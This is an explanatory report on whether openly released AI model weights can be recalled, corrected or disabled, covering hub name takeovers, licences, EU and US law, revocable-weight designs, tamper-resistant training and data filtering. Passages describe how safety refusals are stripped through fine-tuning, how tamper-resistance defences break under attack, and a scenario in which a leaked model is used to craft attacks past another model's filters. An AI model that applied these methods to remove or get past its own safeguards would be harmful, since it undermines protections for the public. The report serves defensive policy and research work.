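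After Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025, Google began checking for abandoned models every day. It now marks them as unverified, which prevents customers from deploying them on Vertex AI. The two researchers had also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but in September 2025 they wrote that the risk still existed. A hub could prevent most of these attacks by never reassigning a deleted account's name. That would disappoint a few people who wanted an abandoned name, but it seems worthwhile to keep malicious code out of other people's systems.

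Developers who withdraw a model can protect its users by keeping the account and leaving a page at the old address that explains what happened. Users can protect themselves by pinning the model, which means specifying the exact version by its commit identifier, a code that the hub's version-control software calculates from the repository's contents and history. An attacker who takes over the name can't easily produce a different model with the same identifier, so a program that requests the pinned version will stop with an error instead of running the attacker's files.

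## Can a licence or a regulator call released weights back?

Neither can reliably recall released weights. Most open licences give a developer no right to demand copies back, and the person holding a copy may not need a licence, because it is unclear whether anyone owns copyright in weights. Regulators can apply more pressure. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to ask a developer to recall a general-purpose model and to fine one that refuses. But the developer would still have to get copies back from people it can't identify, many of them outside Europe.

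### What the licences allow

A licence gives someone permission to do things that copyright would otherwise forbid, such as copying a file or publishing an altered version. A developer that wants its weights back needs a right to end that permission and a right to make the holder delete the file.

Microsoft's researchers released WizardLM-2 under Apache 2.0, which gives recipients a copyright licence that is "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, no-charge, royalty-free, irrevocable". Anyone who redistributes the files must include the licence text and keep the notices. Recipients also get a separate licence to the developer's patents, which ends if they sue someone for patent infringement over the same work. The developer cannot cancel the copyright licence on the grounds that it skipped a test or changed its mind. Microsoft could stop offering WizardLM-2, but the licence gave it no grounds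 to make alpindale delete the mirror.

Microsoft might have argued that it never validly granted the licence, since researchers who skipped a compulsory check had no authority to publish the model. It does not seem to have tried this argument, which would have been hard to win. The files were in Microsoft's official Hugging Face account, and courts often hold a company to what its staff appeared to have authority to do.

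Meta released Galactica under a Creative Commons licence for non-commercial use. Under its terms, the licensor may stop distributing the work at any time, but "doing so will not terminate this Public License". Anyone who breaks the terms, for instance by selling access to the model, automatically loses the licence. They get it back if they stop within 30 days of discovering the violation.

The MIT licence, which Microsoft used for VibeVoice, grants permission "free of charge, to any person obtaining a copy" to use, change, publish and sell the software. It doesn't contain the word "irrevocable" or any procedure for ending the permission, so lawyers can argue either way about whether it can be revoked. Under US law, a licensor can sometimes revoke a permission for which it received nothing in return. But a court might find that the user did give something, by agreeing to keep the copyright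 notice, or that a developer can't take back a promise on which other people have built their products. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court recognised that developers gain economically from open licences even when nobody pays them, which helps the users' argument, although the case was not about revocation. Even if Microsoft could revoke the licence, the text doesn't require users to delete the files.

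Meta kept more control over its Llama models. Under the licence for Llama 2 and its successors, Meta may terminate the agreement with anyone who breaches it, and that person must then "delete and cease use of the Llama Materials". This gives Meta a right of recall only against people who have broken the terms, so if it found a dangerous flaw in a Llama model, it could not use the clause to make other users delete their copies.

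Meta also has to find out about a breach and be able to act on it. Its acceptable use policy forbids military use, but in 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot on a Llama model. Meta replied that the use was unauthorised. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the episode as evidence that such licence terms are often hard to enforce, and concludes that whether people can get the weights matters more than what the licence forbids. Meta could have terminated the researchers' licence, but it would then have needed a Chinese court to enforce the deletion against people linked to the Chinese army.

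Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released under an OpenRAIL licence, a type that combines open distribution with a list of forbidden uses. The licence's copyright grant is irrevocable and copies Apache's wording almost exactly. But the licensor reserves the right to "restrict (remotely or otherwise) usage of the Model in violation of this License", and users must make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model".

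These two clauses would have given Runway little help with a recall. The right to restrict applies only to people who break the licence, and Runway had no means of restricting a file on somebody else's computer. The licence forbids using the model to exploit or harm minors, but making abuse images is already a serious crime, so a breach of licence adds little. The duty to use the latest version matters only if there is a newer one. Runway deleted version 1.5 without naming a replacement, and Stability AI had released the later versions, so a user could reasonably say that 1.5 was still Runway's latest version.

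| Licence | Model released under it | Can the developer end the permission? | Must the holder then delete the file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | WizardLM-2 8x22B | No, apart from the patent licence | No |
| Creative Commons, non-commercial | Galactica | Ends automatically on breach | The licence has no such term |
| MIT | VibeVoice | Unsettled | The licence has no such term |
| Llama community licence | Llama 3.1 405B | Yes, on breach | Yes |
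| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Not in general, but the licensor may restrict forbidden uses | No, but the user should try to use the latest version |

### Who owns the copyright in weights?

All these terms are stronger if copyright protects the weights, but it is not clear that it does. US copyright protects original works by human authors. A developer's staff choose the training data and design the network, but an automatic process then sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. The developer can argue that its choices make the result its own work, just as a photographer owns a picture that the camera recorded. But nobody at the company chose or could have predicted any particular number. The staff also made most of their choices to get a model that works well, and copyright does not protect methods or purely functional decisions. No leading court decision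 has settled the question.

If weights are under copyright, the developer can sue anyone who copies them without a valid licence, including a stranger who got them from a mirror. If they are not, the licence is only a contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who filled in Meta's form and accepted its terms would still have to delete the files after a breach, but someone who took the same files from a torrent may never have agreed to anything. In that case, the termination clause would work better against researchers and companies that gave their real names than against the people Meta has most reason to worry about.

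The uncertainty also affects permissive licences. If copyright does not cover the weights, it makes no practical difference whether Microsoft can revoke VibeVoice's licence, because people who have the files never needed permission to copy them.

Developers might turn to trade secret law instead, which protects valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. That could help with stolen weights, at least against the thief and anyone who knowingly received the files. It doesn't protect weights that the developer itself has put on a public hub.

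### Meta's takedown notices after the LLaMA leak

Meta had a chance to test its rights after the weights of its first LLaMA models leaked through a torrent link on 4chan on 3 March 2023. The researchers who received the weights from Meta had agreed not to use them commercially. Another person then proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's GitHub page for the model, supposedly to save the company bandwidth.

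Meta responded with takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law. Under the Act, a copyright owner can notify a website that a user has posted infringing material, and a site that removes it promptly is protected from liability for it. The user can object, and the site may then restore the material unless the owner goes to court. The procedure suits an owner with a doubtful claim, because the website has a strong incentive to remove the file and no duty to decide whether copyright covers it.

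One of Meta's notices to GitHub concerned llama-dl, a short program that downloaded the weights from another server. GitHub took the program down. That made the weights slightly less convenient to get, but the torrent kept working because it did not depend on any one website that Meta could ask to remove the files.

Other developers quickly built on LLaMA. On 10 March, a week after the leak, the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, software that ran the smallest model on a laptop. Copies of the weights converted for the Transformers library appeared on Hugging Face. One, from the account huggyllama, carried a note asking people to use it only if Meta had already granted them access, but the note couldn't prevent anyone else from using it.

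The licence did influence people who wanted to stay on good terms with Meta. The university researchers behind Vicuna, a chatbot based on LLaMA, at first published only the differences between their weights and Meta's, saying this was to comply with the LLaMA licence. Users had to obtain the original weights and add the differences to them. Anyone with the torrent could do this too, so the arrangement mainly protected the researchers from a complaint.

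Meta does not appear to have sued anyone over the leaked copies, so no judge had to decide whether it owned a copyright in them. In July 2023 it released Llama 2 to almost anyone who accepted its licence, so it had little reason to pursue people who had an older and weaker model. Its takedown notices had got links and programs removed from websites that cooperated, but had made no real difference to who could get the weights. Meta had a better claim than most developers who withdraw a model, because it had never permitted public distribution, whereas Microsoft and Runway had both permitted it in writing.

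### The European Commission's power to request a recall

A regulator can seek a model's withdrawal without owning the copyright. Under Article 93 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. The provider is normally the developer that puts the model on the European market, wherever that developer is based.

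Article 3 defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot, and the Act has no separate definitions for models. One form of recall, returning the system to its provider, makes little sense for weights, because a person can send back a file and still have a copy. The provider would have to get every holder to stop using the model, or find a way to disable it on their machines.

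The Commission can examine a model before it acts, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent experts. It can also start a "structured dialogue" in which the provider can offer to reduce the risk another way, and it can then make that offer binding and close the matter. If the Commission asks for a recall and the provider intentionally or negligently fails to comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power is therefore stronger than the word "request" suggests. Both the power and the fines have applied since 2 August 2026.

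Article 93 would not cover every model that a developer has withdrawn. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission excluded models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, even if they took a lot of computing to train. VibeVoice only reads scripts aloud, so Article 93 probably would not cover it. National authorities can separately order the withdrawal or recall of dangerous AI systems, which could include a product built on such a model.

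Suppose the Commission asked a French company to recall an open-weight language model released under the Apache licence, and the company wanted to comply. Within an hour, it could delete the weights from its own pages and close its hosted service. It could tell cloud companies that offer the model under contract to stop. If it had required an email address for downloads, as Hugging Face allows, it could email those people and ask them to delete their copies. It could also report mirrors to the hubs that store them and publish a clear warning on the original download page.

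The Apache licence would still entitle the people who received the company's letter to keep the model, so the company couldn't threaten to sue them. It would have no address for people who had downloaded the weights from a mirror. But it would have completed the withdrawal and made an honest attempt at the recall. Since the Act defines a recall by its aim, and fines depend on intention or negligence, the company would have a good defence against a fine for the copies it failed to recover. The Commission might still fine it for something it did earlier, such as releasing a high-risk model without properly assessing the danger.

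Article 93 is addressed to providers, and someone in Texas who uploads an unaltered copy to a hub in China is probably not one, because they did not develop the model. The Commission's guidelines treat a person who modifies a model as the provider of the new version only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Compression and most fine-tuning take a tiny fraction of that, so the Commission could hardly use Article 93 against the people who make the most useful copies.

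The Commission could try the hosting platforms instead. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, authorities can order a hosting service to act against illegal content. But a law would first have to make the file itself illegal, and a recall request to one company does not obviously make every copy illegal. Even if a platform agreed to block visitors from Europe, those visitors could get round the block with a virtual private network, which makes a connection appear to come from another country.

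The Commission does not appear to have announced any recall request in the first months of its new power. This is weak evidence of how it will behave, since a structured dialogue can take place in private and a recall is its most drastic measure. Özcan and colleagues report that the voluntary code of practice accompanying the Act acknowledges how hard it is to monitor open weights after release, and encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to users. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) supports open release on the whole, but lists the inability to roll back a release among its drawbacks.

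### Where export controls can still act

The United States has no equivalent of Article 93, but in June 2026 it used export controls to take Claude Fable 5 offline. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce these risks, but only at the right chokepoints. The rules and orders of the past two years suggest where those are.

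The government first tried to control weights directly in January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office. It created a category of controlled technology, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced models, meaning those whose training, including any later fine-tuning, had taken 10^26 operations. Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights to many foreign destinations.

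The rule did not apply to "published" weights. US export regulations generally treat information as published when the public can get it and pass it on without restriction. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) noted that this would exclude many open-weight models from the rule, depending on their licences. A model under the Apache licence would clearly have qualified as published, while one whose licence forbade redistribution might not have. A developer that used such a licence to keep control of its weights could therefore have made them subject to export controls.

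The exemption meant that the government would have controlled a small number of closed models and left most open ones uncontrolled, which *The Open Weight Paradox* criticises. But an export control on published weights would have had little practical effect, because people in any country can download a file once it is on a public hub. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* gives this as the reason that open-weight models have not been subject to the licence requirement.

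The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would scrap the Biden rule, and the Commerce Department has not enforced the requirement for closed weights. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, contrasted the administration's position with earlier talk in Washington of banning open-weight models. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) took his remarks to mean that the administration opposed export controls on open-weight models.

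The June 2026 order against Anthropic relied on a different procedure, the "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department uses these letters to notify a company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports, even if no published rule requires one. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the department cited its powers to place interim controls on emerging technologies and to prevent exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Both uses were new because the department had never treated access to a hosted model as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog raised the question of whether a provider exports anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and receives a reply.

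That question does not arise with open weights, since a foreign user who downloads a model clearly receives the file itself. Before publication, a letter requiring a licence for foreign recipients would probably prevent a US developer from putting the weights on a public hub, where it can't control who downloads them. After publication, the weights would normally fall outside the export regulations, and therefore outside the military-intelligence power, which covers only items subject to those regulations. The department could have used a letter to stop Anthropic from publishing Fable 5's weights, but not to undo their publication.

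A developer could try to satisfy export controls by checking the identity of everyone who asked for its weights. According to an essay in Just Security, such checks would destroy the open access that makes these models useful, and export controls would do little about misuse inside the United States. The objection about access is strong for a model that the developer wants everyone to have, but weaker for a very capable model that it would otherwise keep to itself, since identified researchers would then gain access they would not otherwise have.

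Regulators can also control access to computing power. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on renting advanced US chips through foreign data centres. Data centres that serve companies in China, Russia and some other countries must now identify their end users, and chip sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, need additional licences. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) says the rule is meant to limit China's ability to train its best models on US chips.

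This could slow the development of future Chinese models, but it does not remove weights that people already have. It may restrict use of the very largest models, which need several data-centre processors to run. It has no effect on the use of models that fit on a laptop.

The most capable open-weight models now come from China, which further limits what Washington can do. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* points out that these models are "free of an American off switch" but may be subject to Chinese ones. In October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke reads the proposal as a signal that Beijing could stop the flow of open models, though it is not doing so now. China could forbid Alibaba from publishing its next model, but it would have as much trouble as anyone else recovering the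 earlier ones.

### American proposals to restrict open weights

US regulators have made companies destroy AI models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo-storage company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models developed with users' pictures. In a 2023 case, it also required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to tell third parties to delete models made from customers' images. Such orders can work when the company holds the only copies or knows who has the others, but this is rarely true after a public release.

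Several bills in Congress would let the government stop a dangerous model, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the main ones. Under the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, the Secretary of Commerce could order a leading developer to suspend or restrict its own development, deployment and internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". The order could close a hosted service or stop a planned release of weights, but as described, it would not require anyone else to delete a copy.

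The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu plans to promote, would affect open weights more directly. Companies covered by the bill would have to keep a technical ability to shut down their AI systems, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. A company can easily meet this requirement for a model it hosts. The effect on open weights depends largely on how Congress defines a company's own systems. If the definition included copies in other people's hands, no developer of ordinary open weights could comply, and the bill would amount to a ban on releasing them. If it included only the systems a company runs itself, the requirement would not apply to those copies.

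The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is the most restrictive of these bills. Companies would need government approval to distribute certain advanced models. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, a new federal department could order dangerous systems to be modified or "rendered inoperative", and some violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. The threat of prison might persuade some people in the United States to delete their copies of a banned model, but it would have little effect on people abroad, which may be one reason the sponsors also call for international agreements. The bill is still in committee.

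Anthropic has drafted a narrower law. The government could block a model's release or use only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster that would kill or badly hurt more than 50 people or cause losses above $1 billion. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. These conditions would protect developers from a sudden order like the one Anthropic received in June. But blocking open weights would do little good after publication, so the government would have to meet the conditions beforehand, when there may be little evidence of how people will use the model.

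Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that Senate negotiators were drafting their own bill to let the federal government block unsafe models. None of these proposals had become law by the start of December 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte. President Trump could still veto the bill.

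A law against publishing weights would also face a constitutional challenge. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the government's licensing scheme for exporting encryption software violated the First Amendment, because it let officials block source code before a programmer published it. The court later withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules. Weights are harder to call speech than source code, because nobody can read them to learn an idea. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question open but argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections anyway. In practice that would probably mean clear criteria, short deadlines and quick access to a judge.

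The administration has looked for ways to discourage the use of Chinese open-weight models. According to an essay in Lawfare, the ideas have included making companies liable for hosting them, and Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees with the companies that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that Congress has also advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

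Another proposal would make US companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that three people told Reuters about the plan, but that it was unclear whether it had much support inside the administration. Disclosure would give regulators a partial list of the companies that hold or use a Chinese model, but it would not take a model away from anyone.

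The nearest thing to a recall so far is an order that applies only to the US government. On 19 October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek products from their systems, along with other companies' services that use the model. The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026) reports that the department was worried about sensitive data reaching China. That concern applies more to DeepSeek's hosted service than to its weights, because a copy on an agency's own servers sends nothing to China unless the software around it does. But the order has an advantage over a request to the developer, because it goes to organisations that have the model and must comply.

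Even those organisations may struggle to find every copy. In a joint report on Chinese models published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already used them widely and that much of this use was hard to track. A supplier may have built one into its product under another name, as the maker of the coding tool Cursor did with a version of Moonshot's Kimi. The committee's chairman and his co-author compared the situation to Huawei's telephone equipment, which took years and billions of dollars to remove from American networks. A model built into another product may be harder to find than that equipment, which was physically visible.

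## Can released weights be patched, switched off or made safe in advance?

A developer can patch released weights only for people who choose to install the patch, and it cannot switch off ordinary weights. It could instead publish a model that needs permission to run, but users would lose most of what makes open weights useful. Safety measures built into the weights before release are included in every copy, but people can often undo them. The most durable method so far is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In experiments, this has worked for specialised biology but not for toxic language.

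### Publishing a corrected version

A developer that finds a serious fault in a released model can retrain the model to reduce the fault, upload the new weights and publish a notice. A useful notice would name the faulty version, describe the problem, link to the replacement and list the SHA-256 hash of every faulty file, so that users and hubs could identify unaltered copies.

Derivatives would not match the list, even though they probably have the same fault. Someone who fine-tuned the model would have to repeat that work on the corrected weights and test the result again. People who want the faulty version could also use the list to check that they have found a genuine copy.

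Whether the new files reach existing users depends partly on where the developer puts them. If they replace the old files at the same address, a program that asks the hub for the latest version will usually download them automatically. But developers often give each version its own repository, as *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) observes, and a program that requests the old address then keeps getting the old model. Pinning a model to an exact version also keeps users on the faulty version until someone edits the program.

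Software projects rarely replace the models they use. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 300 GitHub projects that use open models from Hugging Face, and compared each release of a project with the next. The models changed in 14.4% of 2,814 comparisons, while ordinary software libraries changed in 38.1%. Of the 1,426 changes to models, 1,263 were additions and only 44 were clear replacements of one model with another. Developers gave reasons for 328 of the changes, attributing just 11 to an update of a model or another outside component and 12 to the retirement of a model or feature.

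These figures suggest that a developer who publishes a fix under a new name can't expect most projects to switch to it soon. They don't show how quickly people install fixes in general, because the researchers tracked models by name and would have missed new weights uploaded to an old address.

Users of hosted models have a stronger reason to move than users of open weights, because the old model eventually stops working, but many still wait until it does. For *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub for projects that had moved away from models and services retired by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of the moves came after the shutdown date, when the application had already started to fail. Longer notice helped, as 89% of moves were late with the 60 to 114 days that Anthropic gave, compared with 13% when OpenAI gave a year's notice of closing its Assistants API.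 A program that runs open weights on its owner's machine has no shutdown date, so the owner may not notice that anything needs to change.

It is easier to get a corrected version to new users than to existing ones. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) found that about half of the site's 1,000 most popular models changed between snapshots, so people choosing a model today may well take the corrected version. Similarly, most people who download VibeVoice from Microsoft now take the newer model with fixed voices. But existing users can keep running a model after it drops out of the top 1,000.

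Whether users install a correction probably depends more on the nature of the fault than on the quality of the notice. A hospital whose model misreads drug doses has good reason to install it. But if the fault is that a model helps people write ransomware, the users of most concern will want to keep the uncorrected version.

### A response plan that depends on control

The most detailed public plan for dealing with a dangerous model after release does not cover open weights. O'Brien, Ee and Williams wrote the plan, *Deployment corrections* (2023), for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group. Its four stages are adapted from the way companies respond to cyberattacks.

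In the first stage, preparation, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets the conditions that would trigger a response and decides who has the authority to act. It also arranges fallbacks for customers that depend heavily on the model, such as emergency services. In the monitoring stage, staff watch the model's behaviour and use, along with outside sources such as news reports. In the execution stage, they contain the immediate harm, for instance by blocking an account, and then fix the underlying cause. During recovery, the developer tests the repaired model, decides whether to restore it and reviews why earlier checks missed the problem.

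The plan groups possible corrections into five types. The table shows some of them and adds the nearest equivalent for open weights in the last column.

| Type of correction | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block accounts or serve only approved customers | Refuse new downloads from the official page |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of requests per hour | None |
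| Restrict abilities | Filter answers or retrain the model | Publish a new version that holders can ignore |
| Restrict uses | Ban high-risk uses and close offenders' accounts | Forbid those uses in the licence |
| Shut down | Take the model off the market or destroy it | Delete the official copy |

O'Brien, Ee and Williams acknowledge that such restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for models like Llama 2. Their first recommendation is that developers of the most capable models keep control over access, including when a business partner holds the weights. They cite Galactica as a model its developer shut down within three days, but Meta shut down only the demo.

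In one of their imagined incidents, the weights of a powerful model leak, and people use the model to devise attacks on another company's hosted model. The attacks get past that company's filters, and the hosted model begins to give out dangerous biological information. The company can't withdraw the leaked model, so it takes its own model offline and uses a copy of the leaked one to train better defences.

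Developers of open weights can still use parts of the first and last stages. They can decide in advance who may delete a repository, draft a notice, collect contact details from willing downloaders and make arrangements with cloud companies. O'Brien, Ee and Williams point out that most large-scale use of AI, including open models, runs on rented machines in data centres, and that the companies that own these machines could help detect and stop harmful uses. This is the closest thing to an off switch for a very large open model. But a cloud company can do this only if it knows what its customer is running, and it has no control over a model on a laptop.

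### Weights that need permission to run

A weights file is a list of numbers, so it can't run a check on whether its developer still permits its use. To make a model revocable, the developer has to build that check into the software or hardware that runs the model, and has to do so before publication, because nobody can add one to plain weights that other people already hold.

The simplest design uses a licence server. The developer encrypts the weights before publishing them, so the downloaded file is useless without a key. When a user starts the model, the software requests a key from the developer's server. If the developer still allows that model to run, the server sends a key that expires after, say, a week. The software decrypts the weights into the computer's memory and requests a new key when the old one expires. To withdraw the model, the developer stops issuing keys. If users renew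 at evenly spread times, about half of the copies will stop within three and a half days and the rest by the end of the week.

Needing a key from a server to run the model makes the user dependent on the developer. The model stops if the server fails or the developer goes bankrupt, and the developer learns who is using it and when. Keys that expire sooner allow a faster shutdown but make an internet fault more disruptive. The bigger problem for the developer is that the owner of an ordinary computer controls its memory, so a skilled user can copy the decrypted weights and publish them. The published copy will run without any key.

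Trusted hardware is meant to prevent that. Some processors have a protected area, whose memory even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read, and a secret key installed by the manufacturer. The processor uses that key to sign a report of the software running in the protected area, then sends the report to the developer's server. The server checks the signature and replies with a decryption key that only that processor can use. The processor then decrypts the weights inside the protected area and outputs only the model's answers. The processor also needs a clock that the owner can't turn back, or the owner could keep using an expired key.

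One version of this, hardware locking, ties a model to particular secure hardware. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) warn that needing specialised equipment is a significant barrier to practical use and may rule the method out for developers with fewer resources. They think it could help only in niche applications. A user with an ordinary gaming computer might have to replace it. Security researchers have extracted secrets from protected processors before, and a single successful extraction would let someone upload the unprotected weights to a model hub.

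In a split deployment, the developer publishes most of a model's layers, the successive stages of calculation in a neural network, and keeps the rest on its server. The user's machine runs the published layers and sends the intermediate numbers to the server, which returns the result. The developer can end all use by turning the server off.

This makes the model slow, because it has to repeat the exchange for every token it writes. If each exchange takes 50 milliseconds, the exchanges add 25 seconds to a 500-token answer. The user also sends the developer information about every prompt, although in a form that is harder to read than text. The missing layers may not stay secret either. According to Casper and colleagues, attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden portion of a small model, and nobody knows well how the difficulty grows with the size of the model or the hidden share. Keeping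 back a larger share would presumably be safer, but it would make the model more like an ordinary hosted one.

The fourth design uses homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The developer publishes encrypted weights, and only the developer can encrypt prompts in the matching form. Users can run the model on their own machines, but they need the developer to encrypt their prompts and, normally, to decrypt the answers. The computation required currently limits this design to very small models. Casper and colleagues report that existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, so even a model with 7 billion, which can run on a laptop, is at least 70 times too large.

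None of these models is open-weight in the ordinary sense. Anyone can download the files, but nobody can run the complete model without the developer's continuing consent. Users can't freely inspect or retrain it, and they can't count on having the same version next year to check a scientific result. Such a model is closer to a hosted service for which users supply some of the computing power.

Casper and colleagues make the same distinction in a footnote and suggest these designs as a step before full release. A developer could let people use a locked model for a few months, watch what they do with it and withdraw it if necessary. That seems a sensible use of an imperfect lock, particularly for a model whose dangers are uncertain.

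### Training a model to resist tampering

A safeguard built into the weights doesn't depend on a server. The most common is refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests. People who have the weights can remove these refusals, and Hugging Face hosts thousands of models without them. Refusal training mostly changes how a model responds and leaves its knowledge in place, where a later user can recover it.

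Tamper-resistant training tries to make it difficult to restore harmful behaviour through fine-tuning. In one approach, the developer fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model towards the harmful behaviour, measures how quickly it learns, and adjusts the original so that the next copy learns more slowly. After many rounds, the original should be harder to fine-tune for misuse.

Another method, circuit breaking, trains the model on both harmless and harmful text. The training keeps the model's internal activity on harmless text as it was, but pushes its activity on harmful text in an unrelated direction, which is meant to scramble the information the model would need for a useful answer. Researchers sometimes combine this with latent adversarial training, in which they disturb the internal activity to bring out the unwanted behaviour and train the model to behave well anyway.

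The results so far are weak. Casper and colleagues write that the inventors of these defences often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but that the best defences last only several hundred fine-tuning steps when other researchers attack them. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because each step adjusts the weights once after the model has seen a batch of examples, and a batch can include many. Still, a defence that only its inventor has tested deserves some suspicion. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's fluency and general knowledge.

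A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) says that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse "unlearning", a family of methods for removing knowledge from a trained model. It also calls technical safeguards for open weights immature.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If a model never learns something, a later user has to teach it from the beginning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by training language models from scratch with and without text related to biological threats. The team, led by Kyle O'Brien (not Joe O'Brien, who co-wrote the response plan), came mainly from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute.

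Checking hundreds of millions of documents with a large language model would be very expensive, so the team built a filter with two stages. The first searched each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 papers on the subject. About 92% of the documents in the main training set contained fewer than two of the terms and passed without further checks. A small classifier then separated the remaining documents that dealt with the dangerous material from those that were ordinary biology. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computing power needed to train a model.

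Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which came from a set with more instructional and specialised text. The "strong" filter removed every document that the blocklist caught, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main set and 9.36% in the final one. The "weak" filter treated the main set the same way but used the classifier on the final set, where it removed only 4.96%. The team preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so both filters also removed a good deal of harmless science.

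The researchers used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of harmless facts that tend to go with dangerous expertise. They did not test whether anyone could make a weapon. Always picking the longest of the four answers on the original test gave a score of 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others.

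The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version. On the multiple-choice version they beat chance but still did worse than the unfiltered model, and circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge slightly more. The team saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

The filtered models resisted tampering much better than the others. They still showed substantial resistance after the researchers fine-tuned them on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier defences applied after training had withstood. When the team instead trained the models further on harmless Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while filtering kept working. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents could therefore disable circuit breaking without meaning to.

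But O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much training. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed rent of $3 an hour each. They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing power. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble than harmless substitutes.

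That cost would stop most individuals, but only one person or group has to restore the missing knowledge. They can then publish the result as a derivative for everyone else to download. Data filtering therefore delays the spread of a dangerous ability until a capable group restores and shares it. For biological weapons the delay could be long, since few people have the expertise and those who do may not want to publish.

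### What filtering did not prevent

A model can use information it never learned if somebody puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at this, so filtering and circuit breaking complement each other. None of the defences, alone or together, held when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the text.

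The researchers note that a person who can find the right paper could also read it without the model's help. This limits the danger for now, but may limit it less as models get better at finding and combining sources by themselves. Human novices search a subject less well than people who know it, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether the same is true of large models that lack knowledge of a subject.

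The team also trained the models on false biology, using papers that another language model had rewritten with errors. This brought no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even wrong biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

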